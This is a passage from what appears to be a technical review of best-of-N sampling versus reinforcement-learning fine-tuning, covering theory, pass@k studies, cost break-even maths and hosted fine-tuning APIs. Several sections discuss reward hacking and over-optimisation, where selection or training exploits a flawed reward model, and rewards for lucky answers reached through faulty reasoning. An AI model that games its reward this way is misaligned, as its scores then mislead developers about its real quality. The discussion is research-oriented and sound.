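The sum is the part of the better policy's probability that $N$ samples don't cover. If $\pi^*$ gives an answer 30% of the time and the base model gives it 1% of the time, then $N = 10$ covers 10 of the 30 percentage points and leaves a shortfall of 20. Sriraman and Block proved that no method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a better trade-off between the two terms, so best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

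The two results differ because a rare, terrible answer can greatly lower average quality while hardly affecting a win rate. Suppose the true quality of E were −300 instead of −3. The average quality of best-of-64 would drop from 1.60 to about −17, but its win rate against the base model would stay at 82%, because E already loses to all four other answers. The cases that Huang and colleagues constructed depend on rare answers whose true reward is far from their score.

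Like Gui and colleagues, Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because comparisons reveal only the order of the answers. They add that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N picks. But they prove that even a tiny pairwise error gives no guarantee about average reward. The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible, and whether to use win rate or average reward depends on the application. Win rate suits a tool that drafts emails, where the user can try again after a bad draft, but not medical advice, because it counts a dangerous answer the same as any other loss.

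In both theories, best-of-N gets worse when $N$ is too large. Sriraman and Block instead draw $N$ answers and return one at random from the top $N/M$. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $M = 4$, the choice is among the 250 highest-scoring answers. On average one of those is E, so the chance of returning it is 0.4%, the same as for best-of-4, and the average quality is about 1.86. Drawing more answers no longer does harm, but the developer still has to choose $M$, and $M = 4$ works well here only because D makes up a quarter of the base model's answers. Sriraman and Block also show that the chi-squared method's win-rate shortfall can be many times larger than their method's. They expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a developer can tune $N$.

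### What the experiments show

Huang and colleagues compared their method, InferenceTimePessimism, with best-of-8,192 on the same budget, using problems with known answers. They generated about 20,000 attempts per problem and used learned reward models to select among them. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to single answers from Mistral-7B on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH), with the reward models in order of size.

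| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| GEMMA-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| LLAMA-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ARMO-RM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 was less accurate than a single answer, and the chi-squared method prevented that drop in accuracy. With the largest, best-of-N did clearly better than the chi-squared method on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues found that, on one problem, the largest reward model gave its highest scores to correct answers, so more samples could only help. They suggest that their method is too cautious in such cases.

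The comparison gives the chi-squared method an advantage because the team tuned $\beta$ but kept $N$ at 8,192. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when $N$ is also tuned. But Sriraman and Block interpret the same results as showing that tuned best-of-N mostly did better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed.

These experiments cannot settle the theoretical dispute because an answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong. With only two reward levels, average reward and win rate measure essentially the same thing, so both theories predict that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. A proper test needs answers of widely varying quality, including some very bad ones. Huang and colleagues tried 128 open-ended prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to separate the methods. Sriraman and Block's paper is purely theoretical.

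### Soft and regularised best-of-N

Other variants still draw $N$ samples but choose among them differently. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N. As $N$ grows, it approaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this method to limit over-optimisation. In the sky example with $\beta = 0.5$, the chance of returning E levels off at 2.8% as $N$ grows, whereas with ordinary best-of-N it approaches 100%.

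Regularised best-of-N, from *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), subtracts a penalty from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest remaining score. Ichihara and colleagues compared three penalties with plain best-of-128, using five reward models and three sets of prompts. They tuned each penalty's strength on separate prompts and scored the results with Eurus-RM-7B.

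| Penalty | What it discourages | Win rate against plain best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | Answers unlike the other samples | 49.0% to 62.2% |
| Length | Short answers | 49.9% to 54.8% |
| KL divergence | Answers the base model finds improbable | 13.9% to 50.0% |

The largest gain, 62.2%, came with the reward model that had performed worse than random choice. With the reward model that agreed best with the judge, the Wasserstein penalty made no difference, winning 49.9% of comparisons on all three prompt sets. These penalties mainly protect against a bad reward model, and a better reward model would probably help more.

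The KL penalty never beat plain best-of-N. Language models give short answers higher probabilities, so penalising improbable answers favours short ones, whether or not they are better. A randomised version of this penalty, which comes with a worst-case guarantee, did even worse. Ichihara and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors were larger than the guarantee allows.

A developer can also combine several reward models, so that a bad answer has to score well on all of them to be selected. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and that training a good reward model takes about as many resources as training a base language model. The paper's method instead uses a single existing reward model and makes selection more cautious.

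### When training is cheaper

All of these variants still generate many answers per question. Let $c$ be the cost of generating one answer and $T$ the one-off cost of RL fine-tuning. After $Q$ queries, best-of-N has cost $NcQ$ and the trained model has cost $T + cQ$. The two are equal when

$$Q = \frac{T}{(N-1)\,c}$$

Suppose training costs \$5,000, each answer costs \$0.002 and $N = 16$. Best-of-16 costs \$0.032 per query, which is \$0.03 more than the trained model, so training pays for itself after $5{,}000/0.03 \approx 167{,}000$ queries. A service with 10,000 queries a day reaches that number in 17 days. An internal tool with 200 queries a day takes more than two years, and best-of-N is cheaper until then.

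Scoring the answers adds to the cost of best-of-N. If the reward model costs \$0.0005 per answer, the extra cost per query rises to \$0.038 and the break-even point falls to about 132,000 queries. The cost of building the reward model doesn't affect the comparison, because both methods need one.

The calculation only makes sense if $N$ is the number of samples best-of-N needs to match the trained model's quality. If the trained model is only as good as best-of-4, then $N = 4$ and the break-even point rises to about 833,000 queries. Training a model to imitate best-of-N, as BOND does, is meant to keep the quality of a large $N$ while generating only one answer per query.

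Best-of-N has an advantage when users' preferences change. Ichihara and colleagues point out that the developer then has to retrain a fine-tuned model, but with best-of-N only has to update the reward model. If the developer has to repeat the \$5,000 training run every month, the service needs 167,000 queries a month to justify the cost.

### Answers the base model almost never gives

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the base model has produced. If the base model gives a particular answer with probability $p$, you need about $0.69/p$ samples for an even chance of seeing it at least once. An answer that appears once in 100,000 attempts would take about 69,000 samples per question. Sriraman and Block proved that even with a perfect reward model, matching a policy that makes some answers $M$ times as likely as the base model does can take roughly $M$ samples.

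The exact optimum of RL fine-tuning multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and, unlike with best-of-N, is not capped at $N$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 1.5 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million.

Training still has to find a good answer, but it can do so in stages. Suppose a good answer requires five independent choices, and the base model makes each one correctly one time in ten. It will produce the complete answer once in 100,000 attempts on average. If the reward model gives partial credit, training can make each good choice more common, because many of the model's samples already contain one or two of them. Once each choice has a probability of one half, the model will produce the complete answer once in 32 attempts on average.

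Without partial credit, training fails for the same reason as best-of-N, since the samples almost never contain anything to reward. The developer then has to supply example answers, like those OpenAI's contractors wrote for the first step of InstructGPT.

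## The same question for tasks with checkable answers

For many problems in mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. RL fine-tuning with such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it has become the standard way to train models to reason. A correct checker can't give a high score to a wrong answer, which removes one of the main weaknesses of both best-of-N and RLHF. Researchers still disagree about what this training adds beyond letting the original model make many attempts at each problem.

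### Rewards from a checker

In RLVR, the model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) and then a final answer. The checker compares the answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Developers usually train on these rewards with GRPO. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, the model learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all correct or all wrong.

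*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that the method only works for tasks with a checker, such as mathematics and competitive programming. No program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful. The reward also depends only on the final answer, so a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number receives the full reward.

### Pass@k and the perfect selector

Researchers usually compare RLVR models with their base models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. To estimate it, researchers draw $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

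$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%. The benchmark score is the average pass@$k$ over all problems.

Pass@k equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect selector, which finds the correct answer whenever there is one. Suppose a base model solves every problem 5% of the time, while a tuned model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest:

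| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the tuned one at 18 attempts. But a user who doesn't know the answer has no perfect selector, and picking one of the 100 answers at random would be right only 5% of the time. Even with a selector that accepts every correct answer and rejects 95% of wrong ones, the first accepted answer is correct only 51% of the time, so the user would do better with a single answer from the tuned model.

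### The evidence that base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR models with the same models before RLVR training. For mathematics, they used LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested these on six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to a competition for strong high-school students (AIME 2024). They also tested models for programming and visual reasoning.

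The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. Two models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models eventually overtook them too.

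The trained models solved few problems that their base models never solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model never did, while the base model solved four that the trained model missed. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers on two AIME problems. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ways to reason.

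Their most controlled experiment gave less dramatic results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
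| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

With 256 attempts per problem ($k = 256$), PPO and RLOO matched the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six algorithms were slightly ahead of it on MATH500. The clear loss came with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, GRPO's score rose three points with one attempt but fell more than four with 256.

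This loss doesn't follow from the RL objective. With rewards of 0 and 1, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective turns a success rate of $p$ into

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

which is higher than $p$ for any problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. With $\beta = 0.2$, a success rate of 5% becomes 89%, and a rate of one in 100,000 becomes about one in 670. A perfectly trained model would therefore match or beat its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues left out the KL penalty in these runs, but the best possible model without it would solve every solvable problem, so it wouldn't lose to the base model either.

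The loss must therefore come from training. One plausible cause is that training seldom reinforces rare solutions. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer. Reduced variety explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained models' sampling temperature to make their outputs as varied as the base model's, the trained models still did worse.

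### Longer and broader training

One reply is that the experiments stopped too early or trained on too narrow a range of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that support this. The ProRL researchers trained for much longer than usual and found new reasoning patterns, though they acknowledged a loss in pass@k. They suggested that earlier runs had covered a single domain, such as mathematics, and ended before the model could really explore. The AceReason-Nemotron team reported statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems.

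Longer training alone doesn't seem to be the answer, because it lowered pass@256 in the Omni-MATH experiment. But that experiment used only 2,000 problems from one domain, so it doesn't test long training combined with varied tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training with a curriculum produces gains beyond the base model. Yue and colleagues, whose largest model had 32 billion parameters, left open whether larger-scale training could eventually overtake the base model.

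### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Wen and colleagues argue that pass@k overstates the reasoning ability of base models, because a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought several times.

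On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k but stayed behind on CoT-pass@k at every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. Results differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, an easier competition, because the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics questions and many answers in formats the model hadn't trained on.

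Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, it earns a higher advantage on average. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts are sound, and sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.41, so the average GRPO advantage is about 1.0 for sound attempts and −0.4 for unsound ones. The argument applies only to the training problems, and lucky guesses still earn a reward. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but many of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

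Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the base models' success at large $k$. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME 2024 problems that their models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems (they left out an ambiguous seventh), and the trained model for four of six. They found the same crossing pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. But they checked only a few AIME problems by hand, and Wen and colleagues relied on a fallible judge. If that judge was harsher on the base model's less orderly solutions, it would have exaggerated the gap.

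### Training on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the loss at large $k$ to the way RL rewards correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, using only the model's correct answers in one run and only its wrong answers in another. They also trained it on both, giving correct answers a tenth of their usual weight.

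| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Mixture | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, training on wrong answers alone achieved nearly all of GRPO's gain with one attempt per problem and lost nothing with 256. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each difference there at $k = 256$ is a few problems.

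The reason is how each update changes the scores that determine the next token's probability. Suppose the next token can begin one of two valid methods, with probabilities of 50% and 20%, or a mistake, with a probability of 30%. Rewarding the first method raises its score in proportion to $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and lowers the other valid method's score by $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. Penalising the mistake lowers its score by $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ and raises the two methods' scores by 0.15 and 0.06. Repeated rewards therefore concentrate the model on whichever method it already favours, while penalties remove errors and keep other valid methods available.

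These results fit the view that RLVR mostly refines existing ability. Zhu and colleagues say that penalties redistribute probability according to the model's existing probabilities and don't introduce entirely new behaviour. But the results also show that accuracy on one attempt can improve without reducing what the model can solve in many. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) goes further by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning and using those answers as training material.

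### Sampling from the base model without a checker

If training mainly makes good answers more probable, a better way of sampling might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method that needs no training, reward model or checker. The method is designed to sample each complete answer with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

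Unlike the new method, lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for what comes later. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with probabilities of 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, the new method chooses the first opening 57% of the time, because $0.4^2 = 0.16$ is more than $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$. Sampling at the equivalent low temperature chooses it only 31% of the time, because the second opening has a total probability of 60% and $0.6^2 = 0.36$ is more than $0.16$.

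Sampling exactly from this distribution is infeasible, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to approximate it. The model writes a block of text, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point. The algorithm keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are under the base model, with a correction for how likely the rewriting process was to produce each. It tries ten rewrites per block before moving on.

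For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy with a single final answer was as follows. The GRPO model had trained on mathematics problems only.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

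On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone gave two thirds of GRPO's improvement, so ordinary sampling is a weak baseline for judging what RL adds. The new method gave 87% of GRPO's improvement, and it beat GRPO whenever it had more than one attempt. Its largest advantages over GRPO came with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, but GRPO was a weak comparison there because it had barely improved mathematics and had cut programming accuracy from 21.3% to 13.4%.

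Unlike pass@k, these results measure accuracy that a user could get. The drawback is that the method generated about nine times as many tokens per question as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) proposes a version guided by the model's uncertainty.

### GRPO against fine-tuning on correct answers

A developer can also sample answers from the base model during training and fine-tune on those that pass the check, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared this with GRPO using Qwen3-4B-Base and artificial counting problems, such as finding the median of a filtered list of integers. Both methods used the same checker and 100 training problems of mixed difficulty, and each sampled 19,200 answers.

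| Method | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, random sampling | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |

GRPO's lead in the first column was 9.2 points, and it ranged from 8.4 to 10.9 points across three sets of training problems. GRPO led even though the fine-tuning runs had a search over 27 settings and GRPO had none. Most of its gain came from hard problems, where accuracy rose from 29% to 58%. But GRPO did not raise the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, so the model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve.

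Fine-tuning may have done badly because most of the answers it trained on came from easy problems. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from hard ones. Chaudhry also tested three rounds of fine-tuning, each on answers from the latest model, and this closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO on one set of problems. Other studies he cites found that filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO when it used new answers at every iteration. His experiment used one small model and one artificial task, so it supports only the conclusion that fine-tuning on a single batch of correct answers from the base model was not a substitute for RL in this setting.

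### What this means for the best-of-N claim

The claim that RL does worse than best-of-N concerned learned rewards. A reward model used for training can also select among sampled answers, so anyone who could have run the training could use best-of-N instead. With verifiable rewards, the checker usually needs a known solution. A developer has these for the training problems, but a user with a new question does not. The base models' lead at large $k$ is therefore not evidence that best-of-N would give that user better answers. The user would need a learned selector, and Huang and colleagues found that selecting with a weak one can give worse results than taking a single answer.

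The lead does matter when a checker is available at the time of use, such as when a programmer has a thorough set of tests. Best-of-k then achieves the full pass@k score, and a developer who can run hundreds of attempts may do better with the base model, or with a model trained mainly on its mistakes. The RL-trained model is usually better when only a few attempts are possible.

The RLVR results are also evidence that PPO's value function isn't the general cause of RL's weaknesses. In the Omni-MATH experiment, PPO did about as well as RLOO and slightly better than GRPO, though neither of those methods uses a value function. The value function could still cause problems in RLHF, where the rewards are noisier.

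## What a closed model's API lets a customer change

RL fine-tuning needs gradients through a model's weights, so only someone who has the weights, or can use a training service run by their owner, can do it. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* lists this as its second complaint. The restriction applies to customers but not to owners. OpenAI, for example, used PPO to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT while keeping GPT-3's weights private.

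### The step a customer cannot take

The policy-gradient algorithms described earlier, such as PPO and RLOO, all build on the same expression for how the average reward $J$ changes with the weights:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, or how much better an answer scored than expected, and $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to every weight in the model. A customer who receives only text can calculate $A$. For the question about why the sky is blue, they can sample answers A, B, C and D through the API, score them with their own reward model, and find that D has an advantage of 1.6 under RLOO.

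The customer cannot calculate $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the gradient that shows how the probability of answer D would change if each weight moved slightly. Some APIs return $\log \pi$, but the customer can't calculate the gradient from that value alone. Even with the gradient, the customer couldn't change the weights.

### Four grades of access

How much a customer can do depends on what the owner provides:

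1. **Weights.** The customer can calculate gradients, use any training algorithm and reward, and keep the resulting model.
2. **A training service with the customer's own grader.** The owner calculates the gradients and keeps the weights. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which is a program or model that scores answers.
3. **Log-probabilities.** The API returns the log-probability of each token in an answer, and sometimes those of the most likely alternatives. The customer can't change the model but can see which other tokens it nearly chose.
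4. **Text only.** The customer gets finished answers, which is enough for best-of-N sampling.

A higher grade of access doesn't always include the lower ones. For example, a model can have a training service but not offer log-probabilities. Some owners offer hosted training without a grader. OpenAI added DPO for three GPT-4.1 models in June 2025, according to its *Changelog*. Customers could fit those models to recorded preferences but couldn't have new answers scored during training.

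Companies that host open-weight models, whose owners publish the weights, give customers the most freedom. The cloud company Crusoe runs the training and returns the tuned weights as a file that customers can use anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). The data company Snowflake lets customers write their own training loops. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* lists reinforcement learning among the supported methods, with the option to update either all the weights or a small set of added ones.

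### How a hosted RL service works

OpenAI's hosted service fine-tuned o4-mini, a small reasoning model from April 2025. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the procedure. The customer writes a grader, uploads training and test prompts, and starts the job. For each prompt, the service samples several answers, scores them with the grader, and makes a policy-gradient update that favours the higher-scoring ones. The customer can stop at any saved checkpoint and use the tuned model through the ordinary API.

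The guide's example is a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Each answer has a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. Half of the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the reference answer. The other half depends on a score from 0 to 1 that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gives the explanation.

One question asks whether the company encrypts data in transit. The policy doesn't mention this, so the right verdict is "needs review". Suppose the service samples four answers and subtracts their mean reward of 0.53, as GRPO does before dividing by the standard deviation:

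| Verdict | Explanation score | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs review | 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.47 |
| Needs review | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.22 |
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.28 |
| Yes | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.41 |

The update makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable. The customer controls the gradient's direction through the grader, without seeing the gradient itself. GPT-4o acts as a reward model here, so over-optimisation is a risk.

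The guide lists several conditions for the method to work:

- **Experts agree on the answer.** If careful experts who work independently reach different conclusions, the guide advises customers to reconsider or reframe the task.
- **The available graders can score the task.**
- **Scores vary.** A model that already gets the minimum or maximum score on everything gives training nothing to reinforce.
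- **The model sometimes succeeds.** Training cannot improve a success rate of zero.
- **Guessing doesn't pay.** On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses still earns the reward half the time. If the customer splits the two options into ten equally likely ones, guessing succeeds only 10% of the time.

The condition about experts matters for the third complaint, about preferences. If a customer's users want different things from the same prompt, the task is of the kind OpenAI advised against, even though the customer could tailor the grader to a single user.

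The amount of data needed was modest. OpenAI suggested starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, and accepted up to 50,000.

### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning platform

OpenAI first offered RL fine-tuning in a research programme and then opened it to verified organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*. Exactly a year after that, the company began to close its whole self-serve fine-tuning platform. The later dates in this timeline come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and a newer version of that page, updated in November 2026.

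| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces the research programme |
| 7 May 2025 | Verified organisations can apply RL fine-tuning to o4-mini |
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never used fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o4-mini and its tuned versions |
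| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled shutdown of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, including tuned versions |

The RL service probably ended before the platform's official closing date. It supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI had dropped from its list of upcoming shutdowns by November, suggesting that the model was shut down in October as planned. Existing customers can still train some older models with other methods until January, but not for long-term use. A version of GPT-4.1 tuned in the first days of January would stop working about a week later unless the customer arranged dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says is possible in some cases.

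No changelog entry up to 24 November 2026 reopens fine-tuning or extends it to the GPT-5 or GPT-6 models. The notices cover only self-serve fine-tuning, so they don't rule out private agreements with large customers.

For OpenAI's models, the complaint was therefore accurate when Han and colleagues made it in 2024. It became wrong for o4-mini in May 2025 and has been largely accurate again since the shutdown date.

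### RL tuning from Google and Amazon

Google offers a similar service for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model from its faster and cheaper line. The customer provides a reward function, which can be a program, a language model acting as judge, or a custom combination. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed Flash as the only supported model, available for tuning only through a beta version of the API.

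The service uses LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and add a small trained correction. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the tuned model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of width 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Google can keep one copy of Gemini running and apply each customer's adapter as needed.

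Google's advice about suitable tasks is broader than OpenAI's. It recommends RL tuning for reasoning problems, creative writing and matching human preferences, as long as the customer has a way to judge the answers. Customers can also fine-tune the model on example answers before applying RL, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This helps when the original model almost never succeeds.

Each answer from a tuned Gemini model costs 1.5 times as much as one from the base model, which changes the earlier break-even calculation. If training costs $T$ and a base-model answer costs $c$, the tuned model becomes cheaper than best-of-N after

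$$Q = \frac{T}{(N - 1.5)\,c}$$

queries. With the earlier figures of \$5,000 for training, \$0.002 per answer and $N = 16$, the break-even point rises only from about 167,000 queries to 172,000. If the tuned model is only as good as best-of-2, though, it doubles from 2.5 million to 5 million.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, first offered RL fine-tuning on its Bedrock platform for Nova, Amazon's family of closed models. In February 2026 it added two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Customers can write rule-based graders, use a language model as judge, or run their own grading code. They can also test checkpoints saved during training.

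Customers can therefore still apply RL fine-tuning to an OpenAI model, but only to a small one whose weights OpenAI has published. The February announcement did not add Anthropic's Claude. In 2024, AWS offered fine-tuning for an early Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, but customers had to supply example answers and could not use a grader.

None of these services covers a provider's most capable model, so a customer who wants RL fine-tuning has to start from a smaller or older one. Even after training, that model might do worse on some tasks than the newest model does without tuning, especially if the customer can afford to sample the newest model several times.

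### Log-probabilities

Log-probabilities give a customer far more information per request than text does. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of beginning its answer with "Yes". A customer who sees only text must estimate that chance from repeated samples. The standard error after $n$ samples is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/n}$, so reducing it to one percentage point takes 2,100 samples. An API that returns log-probabilities gives the exact figure in one request if "Yes" is among the tokens it reports.

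Several ways of adapting a model without changing its weights depend on the probabilities it assigns to text. Karan and Du's sampling method, for example, has to compare the model's probabilities for two versions of an answer.

OpenAI's newer models offer log-probabilities less consistently. Developers compared their experiences on the company's forum in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. One quoted an error message for GPT-5 models that log-probabilities aren't supported with reasoning models. GPT-5.1, which can answer without reasoning first, returned them again. In one developer's tests, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. Another developer later obtained 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but got an error from its mini version. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 errors look more like technical faults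 than a deliberate policy.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities from GPT-6 models only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they never return log-probabilities. Astra was OpenAI's most capable model when it came out in September 2026. Customers who need log-probabilities have to use a weaker model and switch off its reasoning. Every model in the previous family, GPT-5.6, had the "none" setting.

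The same rule removes control over temperature. Customers can still use best-of-N with GPT-6 Astra, but they can't raise the temperature to get a wider range of answers to choose from. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and mentioned no change to log-probabilities in the announcement.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the restriction, but log-probabilities are harder to interpret for reasoning models. If $z$ is the hidden chain of thought, the probability of a visible answer is

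$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

An API could easily report $\pi(y \mid x, z)$, the probability of an answer $y$ given the reasoning $z$ that the model happened to write, but computing the overall probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ requires a sum over every possible chain of thought. Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning leads to "yes" and 30% to "no", and the model's final answer matches its reasoning 99% of the time. After reasoning toward "yes", the API would report a 99% probability of "yes", although the model gives that answer only about 70% of the time. This makes log-probabilities less useful, but it doesn't force an owner to withhold them, because the 99% is still correct for that chain of thought.
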